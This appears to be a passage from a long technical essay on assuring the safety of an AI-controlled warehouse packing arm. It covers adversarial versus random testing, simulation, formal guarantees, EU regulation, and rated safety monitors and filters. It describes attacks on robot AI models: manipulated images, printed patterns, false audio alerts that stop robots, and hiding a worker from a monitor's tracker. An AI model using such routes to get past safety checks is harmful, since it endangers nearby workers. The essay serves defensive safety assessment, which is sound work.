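Suppose one input in 100,000 makes the arm swing a blade at the packer. Three hundred random trials would all miss that input with probability $(1-10^{-5})^{300}$, or about 0.997. Even 100,000 trials would miss it more than a third of the time. An arm that makes 360 picks an hour would encounter such an input about once every 278 hours, so 300 clean trials are weak evidence of safety even without an attacker. An attacker who knows the input can use it every time, which raises the rate of dangerous swings from one in 100,000 to nearly 100%.

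The $3/n$ limit does not hold against an attacker because it describes an average. Let $h(x)=1$ if input $x$ leads to harm and 0 otherwise. Random testing estimates $P_{x \sim D}(h(x)=1)$, the probability of harm when inputs come from the everyday distribution $D$. An attacker needs only one input they can produce for which $h(x)=1$, however small its probability under $D$. A printed pattern that nobody would produce by accident has a probability of practically zero, so more random trials would not help to find it.

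Conventional software has the same weakness. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only roughly once every 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users could ignore those faults, but someone who knew how to trigger one could do so on the first day.

An attack and an accident can cause the same mistake. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, gives the example of a laser sensor that misreads the scene because of either a hostile pulse or an unlucky reflection. Random trials in a warehouse with shiny surfaces would probably include some reflections, but they would not measure how often a person with a laser could fool the sensor.

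In adversarial testing, the tester acts as an attacker and searches for harmful inputs. A single dangerous movement that the tester can reproduce disproves any claim that the policy never makes one. The tester also learns what caused the movement, so the manufacturer has something to repair.

A failed search is much harder to interpret. The attempts are not random draws from the attacks that future intruders will try, so no equivalent of the $3/n$ rule applies to the number of attempts. The result depends on the tester's skill, time and access to the model, and on whether the tester adapted to the defence. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one retrained model's success rate roughly halved when the attacker prepared a new attack against it.

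An assessor can still quantify a narrower claim. If a laboratory draws 300 attacks at random from one documented method and none causes harm, the assessor can estimate that at most about 1 per cent of attacks from that method would cause harm. This limit does not apply to other methods, which a real attacker can choose to use.

A laboratory could also measure how well it searches for weaknesses by having a separate team plant known ones, such as hidden triggers, in copies of the model and count how many the testers find. If the testers find nine out of ten, a clean result on the real model is much stronger evidence than if they find two. The planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones, so the score is probably optimistic, but without a check like this, testers could find nothing simply because they searched poorly, and the laboratory might not know.

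### Grading words and grading movements

Grading the packing arm's replies would not measure its movements. The arm might agree to pass a tea towel and then pick up a knife, or it might agree to do something harmful that it is physically unable to do. Feng and colleagues point out that text-based safeguards do not verify whether an action respects the limits of the robot's joints, hardware and surroundings.

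They recommend closed-loop benchmarks, in which each movement changes what the robot perceives next, as in operation. A test that shows a model recorded images and grades each predicted movement separately cannot detect a mistake that grows over several steps.

An action-level test therefore has to record physical events:

| What to record | What it is for | Example from the packing arm |
|---|---|---|
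| Camera images, instruction and software version | Repeating the trial and finding a manipulated input | The picture on the bench when the arm chose the knife |
| Position and speed of the arm and whatever it carries | Checking distance and speed limits throughout the movement | The closest approach of the blade's tip to the dummy |
| Contacts, with force, pressure, place and duration | Comparing them with the limits for each part of the body | The edge of the blade against a fingertip |
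| State of the objects, including after the task ends | Finding delayed hazards | A hot package left where the packer will reach |
| Stops and slowdowns by the safety controller | Distinguishing a policy that moved safely from one that something else stopped | A scanner stop just before contact |
| The harm that would result | Weighing a rare cut against a frequent bruise | The injury expected from the measured contact |

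Recording how close a robot comes to the limit is more informative than recording only a pass or fail. An arm that always stays 30 centimetres outside the limit and one that clears it by a millimetre both pass every trial, but the second is likely to fail soon. Measuring the distance doesn't help against an attack that turns a wide margin into a collision in one step.

Automatic scoring needs checking too. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of 200 simulated scenarios counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5 per cent. The same five scenarios did this in every evaluation, whichever model was running, so the fault was in the starting positions. The remedy was to exclude those scenarios and watch the recording of every claimed success.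 A safety test can contain the opposite error, for example if a run that crashes at once counts as a run in which nobody got hurt.

Human graders make mistakes as well. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study of robot policies trained on many tasks, included nearly 2,700 trials on real robots. A second check of about 27 per cent of these trials found discrepancies in 2.31 per cent of the success results and 6.25 per cent of the answers across all the detailed questions about what had happened. These rates are reasonable for comparing two policies but too high to support a claim that a robot fails in less than 1 per cent of trials, because grading errors could outnumber the failures. An instrumented dummy that measures contact would reduce this problem, but it would not detect the hot package.

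### From the simulator to the real arm

Simulation could cover 3 million hours of picking in less than two weeks, but the resulting limit would apply only to the simulated arm. At 360 picks an hour, 3 million hours is about a billion picks, which a thousand computers could finish in that time if each simulated one pick per second.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines whether a tester can combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still make a valid statement about real performance. One way to do this is to run some trials in both settings, measure the average difference, and use it to correct the large simulated sample:

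$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

Here $f$ is a simulated result, $y$ is the real result of the same trial, $N$ is the number of extra simulated trials and $n$ is the number of paired trials. Suppose the arm breaks a distance limit in 8 per cent of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, the real arm breaks it ten times and the simulated arm seven times. The correction is three percentage points, so the estimate for the real arm is 11 per cent.

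According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a method of this kind saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials when the paired results are highly correlated and none when the correlation is near zero. It helps only if the differences between the paired results vary less than the real results do. Saving a quarter is useful to a laboratory, but it would still leave 2.25 million of the 3 million hours, which is too many to be manageable.

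The averages understate the problem for rare failures. Suppose the maker runs 300 paired trials and neither the real nor the simulated arm breaks a limit. The simulator was right every time, but the real arm could still fail in up to 1 per cent of the trials that the simulator passes. A million more simulated trials cannot lower that figure, because they do not show where the simulator is wrong.

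Even if simulation matches hardware under ordinary conditions, it may not match under attack. Camera interference stopped π0-fast completely on a real arm, but in simulation the model still completed three-quarters of its tasks under the same interference. To check for agreement under attack, a tester would need separate pairs of simulated and real trials with manipulated inputs, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that it takes several hundred pairs to show that two correlations differ. Simulation is still useful for finding attacks to try on hardware, but finding none in simulation is weak evidence that none exist.

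### Formal guarantees

A mathematical proof could in principle do what testing cannot, because it covers every input in a defined set, including the one an attacker would choose. A typical robustness guarantee for a policy $\pi$ has this form:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \leq \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert \pi(x') - \pi(x) \rVert \leq \delta$$

Verification software can try to prove that changing the image $x$ by no more than $\varepsilon$ changes the movement by no more than $\delta$. It does this by calculating the range of values that each layer of the network could produce. These ranges usually widen from layer to layer until they are too wide for a proof, and splitting the problem into smaller cases to narrow them can enormously increase the amount of computation.

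Size is therefore a serious obstacle. Well-known early proofs covered aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, about 13,000 weights and five numbers as input. OpenVLA has about 500,000 times as many weights and takes whole images as input. Later tools handle larger networks, but there is no well-established figure for the largest robot policy verified, and such a figure would mean little without stating which property was proved. The defences that Lu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested on VLA models are supported by measured success rates, not proofs. A proof about the action decoder does not extend to the visual encoder that feeds it, so a manufacturer that claims a guarantee should have to state which part of the model the guarantee covers.

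Randomised smoothing doesn't require analysing the network's internals, so it can be applied to much larger models. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer, such as which object to pick up. If the model gives that answer with a probability of at least $p$ under noise of strength $\sigma$, no change to the image smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each of which ranges from 0 to 1.

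The guarantee holds, but only for small changes to the image. Suppose an image measures 224 by 224 pixels, and 100,000 copies with added noise of strength 0.25 all give the same answer. With 99.9 per cent confidence, $p$ is then at least 0.99993, and the guarantee covers changes up to a size of about 0.95. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A printed pattern that fills a twentieth of the image and shifts the colours there by half their range has a size of about 43, far beyond what the guarantee covers. At ten runs per second, checking this one image would take nearly three hours.

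Even a perfect guarantee of this type would show only that the model's answer stays the same when the image is disturbed. If the model already mistakes the knife for a towel in the undisturbed image, it is guaranteed only to keep making that mistake. The guarantee also covers one image at a time, while a packing job involves a long series of images, each depending on the robot's last movement. Formal guarantees are most useful against changes to a camera signal that are too faint to see. They are not yet enough to answer the worker's question about an odd object on the bench.

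### When an update ends the evidence

Everything so far concerns one fixed version of the model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states explicitly that test results support a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. Changes smaller than retraining can also matter. *Physical AI* notes that changing the control rate or the number of past observations alters the system under evaluation.

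Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. If the packing arm fails in trial 250 and the maker retrains the model, the 249 clean trials were run on the old model. They may still be relevant, because the new model is probably similar, but the maker has to argue for that similarity and cannot simply add those trials to the new model's total.

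The law has its own test for when a change matters. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service is a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
- it makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

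Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations. That person must apply the relevant conformity assessment procedure and declare, on their sole responsibility, that the machine meets the requirements. If the machine is part of a larger assembly and the risk assessment shows that the change affects only that machine, only that machine needs a new assessment. People who modify their own machines for private use are exempt.

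| Change to the packing arm in service | Substantial modification? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The maker installs a retraining that it planned and assessed before sale | No | The original assessment has to have covered it |
| The warehouse trains the model to handle machetes, which nobody planned, and needs a new guard linked to the safety controller | Yes | The warehouse becomes the manufacturer and assesses the arm again |
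| The warehouse installs an unplanned model that handles knives less carefully, but no new guard or device is necessary | Probably not | No new conformity assessment under this rule |
| Someone leaves a misleading picture on the bench | No, because the machine has not changed | None under this rule |

The third case is the most troubling for action-level safety. The definition suits mechanical changes, where added danger normally calls for another guard. But when a model becomes more dangerous, the remedy may be better training data or a different instruction, neither of which is a guard or protective device. The person who makes the change also judges whether it needs more protection, and has an interest in deciding that it doesn't. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

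A manufacturer could also stretch the exemption for planned changes to cover every later version by writing in the manual that it will update the model "from time to time". The better reading is that an update is planned only if the manufacturer's risk assessment dealt with what the update could do, because the regulation requires manufacturers to assess the updates they foresee. This is difficult for a VLA model because nobody can fully predict how retraining will change its movements. A manufacturer could instead set limits in advance, such as the permitted goods and a set of tests that every new version must pass.

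Even a full reassessment of the packing arm would follow internal production control, so again no outsider would examine the new model. A learned person detector with an EU type-examination certificate gets closer attention. The certificate lasts at most five years, and the manufacturer must report any modification that may affect conformity and get additional approval for it. The notified body must also follow changes in the state of the art that suggest the approved type may no longer comply. A newly published attack could plausibly count as such a change, and the body would then have to decide whether to investigate. But if neither the product nor the state of the art has changed when the certificate expires, the body renews it without new tests.

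### Monitoring after sale

The AI Act addresses the problem of time differently, by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, obliges providers to collect and analyse performance data to evaluate whether their systems still comply. The data may come from users, and the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Providers must also write a monitoring plan, for which the Commission has to publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027.

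Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule is valuable for learned models, which a company could otherwise retrain overnight. The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, with examples and a reporting form.

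Under the European Union's July 2026 reform, neither article applies directly to machinery. The delegated acts that must reflect them will not cover the packing arm's action policy. For a surgical robot, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because medical-device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

The packing arm's maker has lighter duties under the Machinery Regulation. It must test samples of machines already on the market when it considers this appropriate to the risk, and keep a register of complaints if necessary. If it has reason to believe that an arm does not comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall it at once, and inform the authorities if the arm presents a risk. These duties depend on the maker noticing a problem, and do not expressly require it to collect data on how the policy moves the arm.

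There is a good case that monitoring can make up for limited testing before sale. A thousand arms, each working 2,000 hours a year, accumulate 3 million hours in 18 months, far more than any laboratory could run. The data come from real benches with real goods, which solves the problem of unrepresentative trials. Near misses are more common than injuries, so a maker that records every protective stop could find a dangerous behavior before anyone gets hurt. When a fault appears at one warehouse, the maker can correct it at all of them.

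Frequent updates weaken this case. If the maker retrains the model every three months, each version accumulates only 500,000 hours, and a clean record supports a limit of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, six times the target. Further testing also improves reliability more slowly as the obvious faults disappear. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while running time grew nearly twelvefold.

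Monitoring is weakest against a rare, deliberate attack. The data may show nothing unusual before the first attack, because the harmful input has never occurred. The attacker chooses when to act, and the first sign may be an injury. Arms that run the same model share the same weakness, so an attack that works in one warehouse may work in many others before a report is due. The 15-day reporting limit is reasonable for an ordinary accident, but an attacker can repeat the attack the next day.

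The maker might not recognise an attack. If the arm did not store its camera images, an investigator would find only that the robot had picked up the wrong item, which VLA models also do without being attacked. The attacker could have taken the picture off the bench by then. An attempt that injures nobody would generally not count as a serious incident under Article 73, so the attacker could practise without causing a mandatory report. Storing the images around every protective stop and wrong pick would make an attack much easier to recognise afterwards. It would also give the maker a chance to protect packers from later attacks, though it would not protect the first victim.

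## Whether separate safety functions contain a manipulated model

Many robot engineers would reply that nobody has to prove the packing arm's policy safe. If a separate, rated safety function limits the arm's speed, force, reach and distance from people, a manipulated image can change what the arm attempts but can't take it past those limits. An assessor can then check the safety function with established methods and treat the VLA model as untrusted. This argument is strong for collisions but weak for injuries that depend on what the arm is holding or where it puts things down.

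### The case for an untrusted policy

Anders Billesø Beck, who is responsible for AI products at the robot maker Universal Robots, makes this case in *Physical AI*, a company article unrelated to the survey of the same name. He describes "a safety envelope that runs on top of your applications". The customer sets maximum speeds and virtual fences in the robot's safety system, and the AI application can vary its movements freely within those limits. Beck considers the safety questions largely the same as for any other robot application, but he doesn't think anyone can yet prove that a single network controlling the whole task will work consistently over the long term. The chip maker NXP also calls for independent monitoring that keeps a robot's behaviour "within safe bounds".

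The limits that Beck refers to have ratings. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, the company builds each safety function to PL d with a category 3 architecture. Its *Safety Functions Table* lists a dangerous failure rate below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each function, or less than one failure in about 5.6 million hours. If the arm exceeds a limit, the system stops it and removes the drive power. In June, Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported similar ratings for the SR-1, a robot that works without a fence. Its safety system is rated PL d, with a dangerous failure rate (PFHD) of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the robot gained UL certification after 20 months.

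ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, describes the same approach. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it in full. The report classifies AI by its role in a system. At usage level D, the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". Engineers can then apply existing safety standards whatever the type of model, even if it keeps learning in operation. At usage level C, the AI is also outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety function has to act. For the least understood models at this level, the standards committee knew of no adequate way to reduce the risk.

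A manipulated policy that keeps driving the arm towards the packer changes how often the safety function has to act, so on a strict reading the packing arm is at level C. The integrator could argue for level D by showing that the safety function keeps its rating even if every movement ends in a protective stop. An assessor can check that without understanding the model. The successor to the technical report should offer more guidance, since BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 includes conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled systems. The project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

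Experiments on unmanipulated models also support using a separate safety function. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained VLA models on 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations and tested how well they avoided a human hand holding an object. In the hardest version of the test, the best model overall, π0.5, collided in 10.0 per cent of trials, compared with 12.7 per cent when it was trained on a tenth as many demonstrations per task. At that rate of improvement, adding safe demonstrations alone would be a slow way to protect a packer's hands.

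### Monitors that stop the arm

The simplest way to contain a manipulated model is to use a monitor with its own sensors that stops the arm when it crosses a limit. TR 5469 calls for a back-up built without AI, which can be another controller or a switch that cuts the power. The monitor has to act early enough for the robot to reach its safe state without crossing a limit.

Suppose the packer is 0.6 metres from the arm, and the safety controller limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second at that distance. The arm is already moving at this limit when a doctored image makes the policy command a lunge at the packer. The controller detects the excess speed, but the arm keeps accelerating for the 0.1 seconds before it begins to brake. At 2.5 metres per second squared, it reaches 0.5 metres per second. If it then brakes as hard as in the earlier example, it travels 7.5 centimetres in total. If the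 packer is walking towards the arm, they cover 40 centimetres in that time, leaving a gap of 12.5 centimetres.

The monitor has contained the attack, just as it would have contained a programming error. But the simple calculation of the protective distance assumes that the arm keeps a constant speed while the system reacts. Although that is reasonable for a programmed path, an attacker can make the arm accelerate as hard as possible at the worst moment, so the integrator has to use the arm's maximum acceleration in the calculation. A 20-centimetre blade that the controller did not allow for would cross the remaining gap.

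The monitor's sensors must also be independent of whatever the attacker has manipulated. If the monitor uses a laser scanner and the policy uses a camera, a printed pattern on the bench affects only the policy. If both use the same camera, one pattern could make the policy steer the robot toward the packer and prevent the monitor from detecting the person.

Some newer products make this separation less clear. The chip company NVIDIA offers a robot safety platform called Halos, in which a simple program makes the safety decisions on a processor physically isolated from the AI. In one application, that program relies on an AI system that tracks people through cameras around a warehouse. When the AI finds nobody in a loading area, the program temporarily switches off a forklift's own safety functions so that it can work faster inside a trailer. Another component checks for blocked cameras and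 unfamiliar images, and its alarm switches those functions back on.

This design makes sense because a forklift's own sensors can mistake the trailer walls for obstacles, and TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. But the isolated processor depends on the AI's output. If an attacker hid a worker from the tracking system without setting off the alarm, the processor would work correctly and still switch off the forklift's protection. NVIDIA says the alarm covers problems such as poor lighting, steam and lost connections, but doesn't mention deliberate manipulation.

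### Filters that correct each command

A full stop wastes time when a small correction would be enough. A safety filter changes the policy's command as little as possible before it reaches the motors. Many filters use a control barrier function, written $h(x)$, where $x$ is the state of the robot and the people around it. The state is safe when $h(x) \geq 0$. The filter takes the policy's command $u_\pi$ and finds the closest command $u$ that meets a condition on how fast $h$ may fall:

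$$\min_u \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha(h)$$

The function $\alpha$ is zero when $h$ is zero and increases with $h$. When the arm is far from the limit, $h$ is large and the arm may approach it quickly. At the limit, $h$ is zero and may not fall further, so a system that starts in a safe state stays in one.

For example, let $h = d - 0.5$, where $d$ is the distance to the packer in metres, and let $\alpha(h) = 2h$. The gap may then close at up to 1.0 metre per second when the packer is one metre away, at up to 0.2 metres per second when the packer is 0.6 metres away, and not at all at 0.5 metres. If the packer walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second from one metre away, the arm has to retreat at 0.6 metres per second or faster. If a wall is behind the arm, or it can't reverse quickly enough, no available command meets the condition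 and the guarantee no longer holds.

Parma and colleagues built the separation rules of ISO 10218 into a filter of this type. They define $h = d_{min} - C$, where $d_{min}$ is the smallest distance they predict during a full stop and $C$ is a margin of 0.25 metres. The filter updates the prediction 500 times a second. In simulation, the version that could slow down and swerve only within limits completed 789 laps, compared with 41 under the standard method. It reached 93 per cent of its intended waypoints. On a real UR10e arm, its average path error was 1.1 centimetres, about half that of the version that swerved freely.

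Parma and colleagues conclude that their approach mathematically guarantees safety, but in their recording from the real arm, $h$ fell below zero when the person moved quickly towards the arm. A negative $h$ means that the arm crossed the limit the filter was supposed to enforce, though not necessarily that it hit the person. At times the arm was still moving towards the person while it braked, because its acceleration limits prevented it from reversing at once. The researchers suggest a larger margin as a remedy.

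Parma and colleagues also give no performance level or PFHD for the filter's camera, radar and software, though they mention that certified systems for tracking people have started to reach the market. The software ran in Python on a desktop processor. It missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, and each time the arm repeated its previous command. One repeated command is almost certainly harmless, but a rated system would need evidence that misses don't come in long runs.

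An integrator could put a conventional rated monitor behind the filter, so that a fault in the filter would not remove the protection. But the monitor would enforce the standard's conservative distances, and the arm would lose most of the speed it had gained. The arm can keep that speed only if the filter and its sensors are rated too.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*) worked on rating the sensors and software that detect people. Their prototype has two matching low-cost computers that both detect people, and either can keep protecting them if the other fails. They present it as a practical path towards category 3 and PL d, rather than as a completed rating. The second computer protects against a broken processor, but if both run the same detector, both can miss the same person.

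A filter also depends on accurate information about the state $x$. *GUARDIAN* (2026) addresses manipulated perception by including uncertainty about the state in the filter's calculations. This makes the filter harder to mislead, but the filter will probably restrict the robot more as the uncertainty grows. A filter's interventions can also push a VLA model into situations that its training demonstrations did not cover, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out. The paper uses more varied demonstrations to prepare the model for these situations. Without such preparation, a contained policy may behave more erratically after each correction.

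### Harm within speed and force limits

A safety function cannot enforce a limit on something it doesn't measure, so the packing arm's safety controller must treat the knife and the towel alike. Universal Robots acknowledges part of this limitation, warning in its manual that the safety system does not protect the end effector (the gripper or tool) or monitor how it functions.

The arm could injure the packer at the packing bench in several ways without moving fast or forcefully. It could slowly tip over a pouch of soup that arrived hot from the sealing machine, offer the packer a knife blade-first, or leave a hot package within the packer's reach.

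*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether VLA models avoid actions that are dangerous only because of the objects or the setting. Its paired scenes require nearly the same movement but differ in one critical detail. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove, and in another it inserts an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. If a model completes the safe version and refuses the unsafe one, clumsiness can't explain the refusal.

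The benchmark has 51 tasks in seven hazard categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity. Chen and colleagues trained four VLA models solely on 1,000 safe demonstrations covering ten pairs. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. By the end of training, π0 completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks and 33 per cent of the unsafe ones in simulation.

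Chen and colleagues also recorded whether a robot reached the point just before harm became irreversible. π0 reached that point in 61 per cent of unsafe runs, nearly twice as often as it caused the harm. In many of the runs that ended without harm, therefore, it failed only because it dropped something or missed the target. A safety test that counted only completed accidents would have made the model look much safer than it was.

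They then ran π0 on a real Franka arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby and 100 trials per instruction. The last two columns show the results after refusal training, which added examples of the robot turning back from an unsafe task.

| Task | Safe version completed | Unsafe version completed | Safe, after refusal training | Unsafe, after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
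| Inserting an object into a socket | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

These results are a serious problem for the containment argument. Because both versions of a task need similar movements, a speed or force limit that allows the safe version would usually allow the unsafe one too. This is an inference from the design of the task pairs, since Chen and colleagues did not run a rated safety function or measure contact forces. The hazards also come from homes, and at least one, throwing away a ring, would not injure anyone. But warehouses have similar hazards, such as packing a lighter next to a hot item.

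In these trials, Chen and colleagues gave the model an unsafe instruction without attacking the robots, and the model usually carried it out about as well as the safe one. A model trained only on safe demonstrations would therefore do little to stop an attacker who could alter the packing arm's instructions.

Refusal training worked well, with two unsafe completions in 500 trials. For each task with none in 100 trials, the true rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 3 per cent. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that look or sound alike, including the pair with the baby. A manipulated image could make a dangerous scene look like its harmless counterpart, which Chen and colleagues did not test. A manufacturer that relied on refusal training to protect the packer would also give the policy a safety function, with the legal consequences that has in the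 EU.

Another option is to have a separate AI model judge each task. Chen and colleagues tried this with a vision-language model, which checked the instruction and the camera image at the start and about every 20 steps. On average, it caught 77 per cent of unsafe tasks and wrongly blocked 10 per cent of safe ones. For personal injury, it caught 93 per cent but blocked 22 per cent of safe tasks, and it caught none of the hazards to property. Cui and colleagues found a similar weakness in two models they asked to refuse unsafe instructions. The models refused only 20 and 36 per cent of the most subtle instructions, in 50 trials each.

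*Your Model Already Knows* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes barrier functions that enforce rules about what objects are as well as how far away they are. Such a filter could in principle treat the knife differently from the towel. But it first has to recognise the knife, so the picture that misleads the policy may mislead the filter too. This is the basic difficulty with containing a versatile robot. A conventional safety function is hard to mislead with a picture because it doesn't interpret the scene, and for the same reason it can't prevent harm that depends on what the scene contains.

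A simple additional sensor can sometimes solve the problem. A metal detector in the gripper could signal the safety controller to use the stricter limits for blades, without image recognition. The detector would need its own rating, and it would miss a ceramic knife.

### Attacks that only stop the robot

Safety systems normally respond to doubt by stopping, and an attacker can exploit that. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (April 2026) simulated a home robot whose actions are chosen by a vision-language model. The attacker could add short false safety alerts to the robot's audio input but had no access to the model. When the model was instructed to trust the audio, the most effective alerts stopped the robot in 45 to 84 per cent of trials, depending on which of four models controlled it. With several alerts in the same trial, the highest rate was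 98.3 per cent.

Steinberg and Gal then tried six sets of defensive instructions. The best set reduced the average rate of stops from 67.6 to 9.1 per cent, but counting only stops understates the disruption. When told to distrust all audio, the model Qwen3-VL stopped in 10 per cent of attacks, but in 98 per cent it either stopped, called a person unnecessarily or stalled by acknowledging the alert. The attack accounts for only about 32 percentage points of that 98 per cent, because Qwen3-VL often stalled even without an attack.

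The paper concludes that defences change the form of the disruption without removing it. That conclusion is too strong for Gemini 3 Flash, whose total disruption fell from 77 to 5 per cent under the same instructions. More worryingly, all four models responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine alerts under these instructions. A robot that ignores hoaxes because of them will probably also ignore a packer who shouts that their hand is caught.

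The study covers only the model's decisions, with no physical robot, so it doesn't show how quickly a real arm would stop or what would happen next. It recommends that a language model should not be the only thing that decides whether a spoken warning is real, which is consistent with the containment argument. The packing arm has an emergency stop button that works without the model, so its maker could let the model ignore unverified voices without leaving the packer unprotected. Steinberg and Gal also cite an earlier attack, FreezeVLA, in which manipulated images paralysed robots in 76.2 per cent of attempts.

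Containment can turn a dangerous attack into one that stops the robot. If a misleading picture makes the policy drive the arm suddenly at the packer every few seconds, the safety controller will stop the arm each time. This is much better than an injury, and the main harm is usually lost production.

But a needless stop is dangerous if the robot is doing something that must not be interrupted. An arm that stops while pressing a hand against the bench may keep the hand trapped. If the arm stops while holding a leaking pouch of hot soup above the packer, the soup keeps dripping. A gripper that needs power to hold on may drop a knife, and the Universal Robots manual warns of hazards from tools and grippers when the power is interrupted. A walking humanoid may fall, and a surgical robot may leave an instrument inside a patient. A stop can also create a hazard elsewhere, for instance when the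 sealing machine keeps delivering hot packages to a bench that nobody is clearing.

Frequent false stops also change how people behave. Steinberg and Gal warn that operators may learn to ignore alerts, which would weaken the human part of the protection. A supervisor under pressure to ship orders might widen the scanner's limits or bypass it. An assessor should therefore ask whether the safety function will stop the arm under attack and how often it will do so.

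### Conditions for relying on containment

Containment can support a certificate, or the manufacturer's own declaration, if the manufacturer can show all of the following:

1. The safety function measures something that reveals each hazard it is supposed to control.
2. Its sensors and software do not depend on inputs that an attacker could use to mislead the policy.
3. Its rating covers the whole chain from sensor to brake, including any filter that the argument relies on.
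4. The policy cannot change the limits or switch the function off, and neither can any other unrated AI system.
5. The limits allow for the hardest acceleration, the heaviest load and the most dangerous object within the arm's reach.
6. A stop is safe at every point in every permitted task.

The packing arm can meet these conditions for collisions with blunt goods, but for several other hazards it fails the first or last condition. For each of these, the manufacturer can either limit the tasks, tools and surroundings so that the hazard doesn't arise, or test whether the policy avoids the hazard when someone manipulates its inputs.

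| Hazard at the packing bench | Do limits on speed, force and distance contain it? | What else could control it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm lunges at the packer | Yes, if all six conditions are met | Nothing further for this hazard |
| The arm carries a knife slowly past the packer | Only if the limits always assume a knife | Sheathed knives, or a rated sensor that detects metal |
| The arm offers the packer a blade | No | A closed compartment for knives, or a test of the policy |
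| The arm tips over hot liquid | No | Cooling the goods before the arm can reach them |
| The arm leaves a hot package within reach | No | A guarded cooling rack, or a test that follows objects after release |
| The arm stops with a dangerous load above the packer's hands | No, because the stop creates the hazard | A fixed zone where the arm may not carry loads, and a gripper that holds without power |

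Most of the physical measures in the last column are cheap and don't depend on how the model works. They also remove a hazard whether an attack or an ordinary mistake causes it, which testing the policy can't do. The manufacturer of the packing arm should use them wherever it can. A manufacturer can't avoid testing the policy when the robot's job is to handle the dangerous object in the open, as with a kitchen robot that serves soup and passes knives to a cook.

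Tighter limits reduce the value of a learned model. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI component so much that it only reproduces the limiter's behaviour. An arm that handles only sheathed knives and cooled packages could still learn to handle new goods from a spoken instruction, so its owner would keep most of the benefit. The same approach would leave a household robot with little to do, because it has no fixed bench or agreed list of objects.
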